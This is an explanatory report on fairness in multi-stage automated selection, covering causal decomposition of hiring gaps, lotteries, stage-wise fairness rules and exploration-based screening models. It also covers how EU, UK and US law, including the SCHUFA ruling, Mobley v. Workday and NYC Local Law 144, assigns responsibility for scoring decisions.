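The method also separates the ways group membership affects the result. Suppose 70% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants hold a professional certificate. Among applicants with a certificate, the company used to hire 52% of the men and 48% of the women. Among those without one, it hired 12% of the men and 8% of the women. The model learns these rates exactly, and the company again hires everyone with a score of at least 50%.

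| Route | Gap in past hiring | Gap in scores | Added by the threshold | Gap in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Through the certificate | 8 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total, in percentage points | 12 | 12 | 58 | 70 |

The direct route compares men and women with the same certificate status. Men's past hiring rate was 4 points higher than women's, both among people with a certificate and among those without. The certificate route adds another 8 points, because the share of people with a certificate is 20 points higher among men, and a certificate raises the chance of being hired by 40 points (20% of 40 is 8).

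With the threshold, the company hires only men with certificates. If men held certificates at the same rate as women, it would hire 50% of men and still no women, so the direct gap is 50 percentage points. The remaining 20 points arise because men are more likely than women to hold certificates.

An employer that needs certified staff could defend the 8 points it inherited through the certificate. Whether that argument also covers the 12 points the threshold added on the same route is less clear. Plecko and Bareinboim propose that regulators decide this explicitly. Under what they call weak business necessity, a company could pass on an existing gap but not enlarge it, while strong business necessity would allow both.

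The second and third columns match here because the model learned the past rates perfectly. If they differ, the model has changed the gap before anyone applies a threshold. Plecko and Bareinboim found such a change in records from Broward County, Florida, where courts used the COMPAS risk tool. Race had a statistically significant direct effect on the tool's predictions but not on whether people reoffended. Applying a 50% threshold to the scores then had a marked effect on every route.

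Another test used real patient records from Boston to model a hypothetical hospital that more closely monitors the half of its intensive care patients with the highest predicted risk. The direct effect of race made Black patients less likely than white patients to be selected, while differences in age, long-term health and diagnosis made them more likely to be selected. A comparison of selection rates would have combined these opposing effects into one number.

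Beyond stage counts, this test needs a diagram of what causes what and data on every important factor that affects both, say, the certificate and the hiring decision. Omitting a factor can move part of the gap from one row to another. The method also treats the recorded outcome as the starting point, so if the company's past hiring was biased, the second column includes that bias. The remedy may then be to change the target, as with the health-cost score.

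### Lotteries among nearly equal cases

When a threshold adds most of the gap, an employer can replace part of the decision with a lottery. In the example with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, it could hire each person with a probability equal to their score. The expected gap would return to 2 points. The threshold rule agrees with the company's past decisions 51% of the time, and the lottery would agree 50.02% of the time. The difference is small because the scores contained almost no information.

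Most scores are informative enough that a lottery makes sense only among candidates with similar scores. Suppose an employer has 100 places and scores candidates by their estimated chance of being a good hire. Sixty candidates are clearly good enough, and another 100, with scores spread evenly from 75% to 80%, compete for the remaining 40 places. Group B has 40 of these 100 candidates but only 10 of the top 40 scores. A strict ranking gives group B 10 of the 40 places, while a lottery gives it 16 on average. The lottery lowers the average score of those chosen from 79% to 77.5%, so the employer can expect 0.6 fewer good hires across the 40 places.

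The lottery doesn't use protected attributes, so it avoids the main legal difficulty with other corrections. It also produces useful data, since only chance separates the people in the band who got a place from those who didn't.

The main objection to a lottery is that someone with a score of 80% can lose to someone with 75%, and "the draw went against you" is hard to accept as a reason for not getting a job or a hospital bed. The employer or hospital has to show that the model's scores aren't reliable enough to separate the two. A lottery also doesn't correct bias in scores outside the band. If the model wrongly gave strong candidates from group B scores of 60%, they would never enter the draw.

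### Fairness at every stage or only at the end

An organisation can instead require equal selection rates across groups, either for everyone or only for qualified people. It can apply this rule at every stage or only to the final result. Applying it at every stage is stricter and can lower the share of selected people who are qualified. Emelianov and colleagues measure this effect with the "price of local fairness", which is that share when the rule applies only to the final result, divided by the share when it applies at every stage.

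In a small example, two groups each have 100 applicants, 30 of whom are qualified. The first stage can identify the qualified applicants in group A but can't tell who is qualified in group B. The second stage can identify the qualified applicants in both groups, has room for 130 people and must select 30 from each group.

| Rule | Group A sent to stage two | Group B sent to stage two | Qualified people among the 60 selected |
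|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates only at the end | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| Equal rates at both stages | 65 | 65 | 49.5 on average |

The loss from requiring equal rates at the first stage, expressed as a ratio, is 60 divided by 49.5, or 1.21. The requirement wastes 35 of group A's 65 places on people already known to be unqualified and excludes 35 people from group B about whom nothing is known.

The ratio of 1.6 given earlier was the highest that Emelianov and colleagues measured. It means that precision fell by 37.5%, for example from 80% of selected people being qualified to 50%, although they describe it as a 60% reduction. They had reduced their data on income, credit and reoffending to six yes-or-no features and divided these artificially between the two stages.

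The loss from requiring fairness at every stage depended on when the selector learned people's sex or race. If the selector knew from the beginning, the loss was usually small, but the end-only rule could produce first-stage pass rates up to 60 percentage points apart. If the selector learned it only at the second stage, stage-by-stage fairness caused a larger loss, and the end-only rule kept first-stage pass rates closer to equal. In most cases, an organisation could therefore keep pass rates fairly equal at each stage with little loss by choosing the rule according to when the selector learns this information. In a few cases, both the loss and the first-stage gap were large.

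The main objection to either version is legal. In the example, the end-only rule sends an unqualified-looking person to the second stage if they belong to group B and rejects a similar person from group A. Li and colleagues note that American law restricts both treating applicants differently because of their demographics and using practices with very unequal results, and that European Union law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex. A correction that uses a demographic attribute to equalise results can therefore create a legal problem by treating applicants differently. The Justice Department's objection in 2026 to guidelines that encourage race-conscious decisions makes such corrections riskier for American employers.

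Using protected attributes to measure a gap between groups is safer than using them to decide individual cases. An organisation could compare several screening rules that don't use race or sex on past data, and adopt one that is about as accurate as the others but has a smaller gap. This will not always produce equal rates, and an employer that chose the rule only for its racial results could still face a legal challenge.

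### Choosing teams before the promotion policy exists

Alice had a 35% chance of promotion because her team included the equally qualified Eve, while Frank had a 57% chance on a weaker team. Equal rates at every stage would not have helped Alice. Dwork and colleagues propose choosing teams so that similar people have similar prospects under any policy the company might later adopt.

In this case, the company could draw lots among Alice, Eve and Frank to decide who joins the weaker team. Each would have a one-in-three chance of being the only strong member of that team, and their overall chance of promotion would be (57% + 35% + 35%) / 3, or 42%. If the company instead paid bonuses of 60 to each member of the stronger team and 40 to each member of the weaker one, each of the three would have an expected bonus of 53. The draw treats the three equally under either policy, so the person forming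 the teams doesn't need to know which one the company will choose.

The general method starts with a description of the permitted policies, such as "promote on qualifications" or "pay everyone on a team the same". The designer groups together the teams in which all of those policies would treat similar people similarly. The selection method must then give similar people similar chances of joining each kind of team. For every permitted policy, the expected results of two people *u* and *v* must differ by at most α*D*(*u*, *v*), where *D* measures how different the two people are and α sets how strict the guarantee is.

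A company could also design and test hiring and promotion as a unit. Dwork and colleagues consider this impractical because employers often change their pay policies, and a manager who decides on pay may not know that software screened the applicants' résumés. Their approach requires the two stages to share only the description of permitted policies.

The guarantee fails if a manager picks a policy in response to the people on the team. For example, a manager who dislikes the top performer might switch to equal bonuses to deny that person a larger one. The model of the problem excludes this, but a real company would have to enforce a rule against it.

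People with equal prospects before the draw can also have unequal prospects after it. Dwork and colleagues describe Danielle, whose job offer always carries a 70% chance of promotion, and Charlie, whose offer has a 70% chance of guaranteeing promotion and a 30% chance of excluding it. Their average prospects are the same, but Charlie may take a job with no chance of promotion. Stronger definitions of fairness can prevent this, but they allow fewer ways to form teams. All of these definitions also need an agreed measure of how similar two people are. If that measure undervalues one group's experience, the method will preserve the mistake.

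### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

A model trained on past hires knows least about the kinds of people the firm has rarely interviewed. Li and colleagues designed a screening model that gives such applicants extra credit, so that the firm can learn how good they are. An ordinary model ranks people by their estimated chance of being hired after an interview. The exploring model ranks them by the top of the plausible range:

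score = estimate + bonus for uncertainty.

Suppose the estimate is 20% for one applicant, give or take 2 points, and 18% for another, give or take 6. The ordinary model ranks the first applicant higher. The exploring model adds the margin of uncertainty to each estimate as a bonus, so it scores them at 22% and 24% and selects the second for an interview. The bonus shrinks as results for similar people make the estimates more certain.

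The researchers compared these models with the company's recruiters, who rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé review. All the methods filled the same number of interview places.

| Who or what chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |
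| Exploring model without race, ethnicity or sex | 14% | slightly below 27% (estimate) |
| Ordinary model with a quota | set to match the applicant pool | about 10% (estimate) |

The exploring model produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary one, though the difference was not statistically significant. Both did far better than the recruiters. By the end of the roughly 18 months of data, the two models' estimated results were essentially the same.

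The quota did badly partly because the researchers applied it to each batch of 100 applicants, so it selected about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, however strong the batch was. The exploring model could choose several from one batch and none from another. A quota applied over a whole year might therefore do better, although it would face the same legal objection.

The exploring model also raises a legal question, because its main version used race, ethnicity and sex both to predict success and to calculate the bonus. Removing these inputs cut the Black and Hispanic share from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and raised the Asian share from 43% to 63%. Without the information that most applicants were Asian, the model favored those applicants because it could learn more from their less common education and work histories. The bonus therefore goes to people who look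 unusual in the data, who are not always the people an employer has treated unfairly.

No one used the exploring model to choose real interviewees. The researchers knew the outcomes only for people the recruiters had interviewed, and estimated the rest from applicants with similar records. This is reasonable because the recruiters saw little beyond the same résumés, but a live trial would be stronger evidence. Applicants might also object to being interviewed partly so the firm can learn, though most of them would otherwise have been rejected at this company.

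The biggest limitation is that both models learned from hiring decisions instead of job performance, because only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. If later interviewers are biased against group B, the model will select more people from that group for interviews and then treat their rejections as evidence that they were poor candidates. Roughly two-thirds of the gap for Black and Hispanic applicants at this company arose after the résumé review, so an employer would need to examine the interviews before trusting what the model learned from them.

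## Which step the law treats as the decision

When a model scores applicants and an employee signs the result, the vendor can argue that its customer decided, and the customer can argue that a person did. If both arguments succeed, nobody has to answer for the score, even if it settled most cases. Which stage the law treats as the decision therefore affects who must give the applicant an explanation and what must be tested.

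### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sends banks and other clients a score estimating how likely a consumer is to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

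The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to order anything more. OQ appealed, and the court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to read Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The article applies if there is a decision, if it is based solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

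In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that the score itself could meet all three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. The third condition depended on how banks used the score, and the Wiesbaden court had found that they refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in this way.

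The CJEU wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not demand the logic behind the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank would owe an explanation only if its own step was fully automated, and even then it generally wouldn't have the information to give one. The lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

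Such a score is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, which must include measures against errors and discriminatory effects. In February 2025, the CJEU also limited the trade-secret defence in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A company that relies on that defence must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

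The CJEU did not set a percentage for "strongly". Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, while another reads the applicants' bank statements and refuses 60. The score is probably a decision for the first bank's applicants and may not be for the second's, although the agency did the same thing in both cases. The agency's duties therefore depend on how its clients use the score, which it may not be able to observe.

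Shortlists are a harder case because the effect of a rank depends on how many applicants the next stage can consider. At the invented firm, the recruiter read 100 of the 1,000 files, so no person considered the other 900 applicants. But the applicant ranked 150th lost out partly because the recruiter had no time to read more. The ruling does not settle whether the rank counts as the decision in such cases.

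### The British test looks at the reviewer

The ruling came after Brexit and doesn't bind British courts, and Parliament has since replaced Article 22. The new rule came into force on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when nobody played a meaningful part in making it.

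The CJEU considered how much the score influenced the outcome, while the British test depends on what the person contributed. Suppose an employee at the bank that refuses 97 of 100 low-scoring applicants reads every file and has the authority to disagree, but rarely does. The score could still be a decision under the EU ruling. In Britain, the bank could argue that the employee's involvement was meaningful, so the special rules for automated decisions don't apply.

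An employee's agreement with the score can't settle that argument, because the employee may agree after careful thought or without any. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI and Shoosmiths on public-sector decisions, advises that review must be timely, competent and "more than a token gesture". An organisation could gather evidence by hiding the score from some reviewers, or by checking whether reviewers notice faulty scores, as Allegheny County's staff often did. A signature is weak evidence, because participants in experiments have closely followed biased recommendations.

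British law now generally allows significant decisions to be solely automated, with safeguards, whereas the old rule prohibited this with exceptions. Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Act, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that people would lose the right not to have a computer make significant decisions about them when those decisions don't use sensitive data.

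The meaning of "meaningful" may also change. The Act lets a minister specify by regulation which cases do or don't count as meaningful human involvement. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance, as Emma Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

The test may not cover the stage at which a disparity arises, as with the model for Universal Credit advances. A reviewer who doesn't see the score decides every flagged request, so a refusal probably has meaningful human involvement. The flag is automatic, but it usually delays an honest claimant by only a day, which may not be a significant effect. The disparity for non-UK nationals arose at the flagging stage. Equality law still applies to the flag, but the data protection safeguards may not.

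### An American claim can target one stage

US employment law applies whether or not a decision was automated. In a disparate-impact claim, the plaintiff challenges a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. The plaintiff has to identify the practice, show a significant disparity and show that the practice caused it. Under Title VII, the main federal law on race and sex discrimination at work, the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity.

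The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that an employer can't excuse a discriminatory screen by pointing to a fair final result. The case involved a state agency whose promotion process began with a written exam.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | – |
| Passed the exam | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
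| Got a promotion | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

The state had promoted Black candidates at a higher rate overall, but the Court held that those who failed the exam could still sue because Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete. Promoting 11 other people did not restore that opportunity to the 22 whom the exam had removed. The "bottom line" approach in the federal Guidelines is therefore not a defence in court.

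The law fits the opposite pattern less well, where several slightly uneven stages compound into a large gap. A plaintiff normally has to connect the disparity to a particular practice, and Title VII allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice only if its parts can't be separated for analysis. If three stages each have a ratio of 0.85, the final ratio is 0.61. A plaintiff with thousands of records might prove a significant disparity at each stage, but one with a few dozen might not prove it at any of them.

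An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and they have largely stopped pursuing such claims. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC had earlier supported the plaintiff in the leading AI case, citing guidance that was later deleted. The order didn't change the statutes, so private plaintiffs can still sue.

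### Mobley v. Workday

That case concerns Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Workday argued that laws on employers didn't cover it because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in July 2024. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. If a company hands over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whoever performs that function can be liable, whether they use software or people.

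Lin tested the argument with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know this, so they haven't discriminated intentionally, and if the vendor can't be liable either, nobody is. The CJEU was concerned about a similar gap, although the missing remedy in its case was information rather than liability.

The theory doesn't cover every supplier. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin treated Workday differently because Mobley alleged that its tools recommended some candidates and rejected others, and did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote.

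Lin was deciding whether the case could proceed, so she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but it could come from a simple rule set by the employer, such as a required licence. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She also dismissed the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself.

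In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked her to certify the case as a class action.

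Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings, in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that any agency relationship would have to be judged job by job. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the collective. A hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

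Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence about bias because most applications fail at both sets of employers. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, according to figures from the plaintiffs that Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). Unsuccessful applicants would therefore report the same experience whether or not the features were biased. A useful test would compare each applicant group's pass rate with the feature on and off.

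The plaintiffs have a similar problem. Mobley's string of rejections was enough to start the case, but proving a disparity for people over 40 requires comparing them with younger applicants. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and that their expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation.

### What New York City's audit measures

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since 5 July 2023. Under the law, employers who use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city must have it independently audited for bias no more than a year before using it, even if no one has sued. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) gives the penalties as $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

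The law covers a tool only if its output substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement. Under the city's rules, the employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can therefore conclude that the tool needs no audit, however much the score influences them.

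For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, both of which are at issue in the Workday case.

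The median can be a poor guide to what the employer does. Suppose two groups of equal size have average scores that differ by 0.2 standard deviations, as in the earlier bell-curve example. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the lower-scoring group score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only people who score high enough to be in the top 3% of the higher-scoring group, the ratio among interviewees is 0.62. The published ratio is correct for the median, but the employer doesn't use the median as its cutoff.

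This makes it a component audit, which examines the tool's output at one stage and doesn't follow people to the interview or the job. The data may not describe a single employer, because *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), allows an audit to combine several employers' records. Pooling helps a small firm with few applicants but can hide disparities in particular positions, as it did in the pymetrics data.

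Few employers publish audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. A missing report or notice doesn't prove a violation, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer uses a covered tool. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for public audits up to early November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, although some companies on that list may not have needed one.

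Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, whereas the state's auditors found 17 potential violations. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to changes.

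### How the EU's AI Act sorts these systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems by their intended use, so its duties can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, triaging emergency patients, and helping public authorities assess eligibility for essential benefits or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model that only selects welfare claims for checking is harder to classify, because choosing a claim to examine isn't clearly the same as evaluating eligibility.

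The Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence the decision. A system can qualify by performing only a preparatory task, such as indexing files or translating documents. The exception never covers a listed system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Almost every scoring model in hiring, benefits or triage does this, so vendors can rarely qualify by describing a score as preparation for, say, a recruiter's judgement.

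A tool that translates or reformats CVs could still qualify for the exception, even though a mistake at that stage can lower an applicant's score later. If the software regularly drops foreign qualifications, the scoring model will treat applicants who hold them as unqualified. A developer who relies on the exception has to document the reasons.

Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, test accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use such a system must monitor it and assign competent staff to oversee it. Public bodies must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A person harmed by a decision can ask the organisation to explain the system's role, even if an employee signed the decision. None of these duties requires an employer to publish hiring rates by group, as an end-to-end audit would.

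The Act as adopted applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027. An organisation relying on the later date should confirm it in the amended text. Triage software that is also regulated as a medical device can come under a separate part of the Act with a later deadline.

### Testing the tool or testing the outcome

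Vendors have good reasons to prefer tests of the tool. They can test it before selling it, repeat the test after each update and compare results across customers. They don't control how many people an employer interviews or how its managers choose among them. Workday says that it rigorously tests its products, that customers configure the features differently and that customers decide whom to reject. If customers do configure the features differently, a single test of the product can't show what happens at any particular customer.

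The EEOC's deleted guidance had started from the employer's results. It warned employers that they could be responsible for a tool's adverse impact even if a vendor had designed it and assured them it was fair. Sarah Bana, who worked on the pymetrics study, told HR Dive that buyers tend to take a vendor's audit at face value. An employer that relies on the audit may never compare its own selection rates across groups.

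Outcome tests have drawbacks for employers. They require records of applicants' race, sex, age and disability, which many applicants prefer not to give and some employers would rather not hold. A small firm may hire too few people to learn anything from the results. In the United States, a plaintiff could also use the results against the employer to identify the stage that caused a disparity.

Dividing the work between vendor and customer would solve part of the problem. The vendor could test the model and give each customer the scores and the version used, and the customer could record who passed each later stage. Unless their records could be joined, neither could trace a disparity from the score to the hire. This can easily fail. The Workday data covers millions of applications, for example, but nobody can use it to calculate an impact ratio for people over 40 because the ages are missing.
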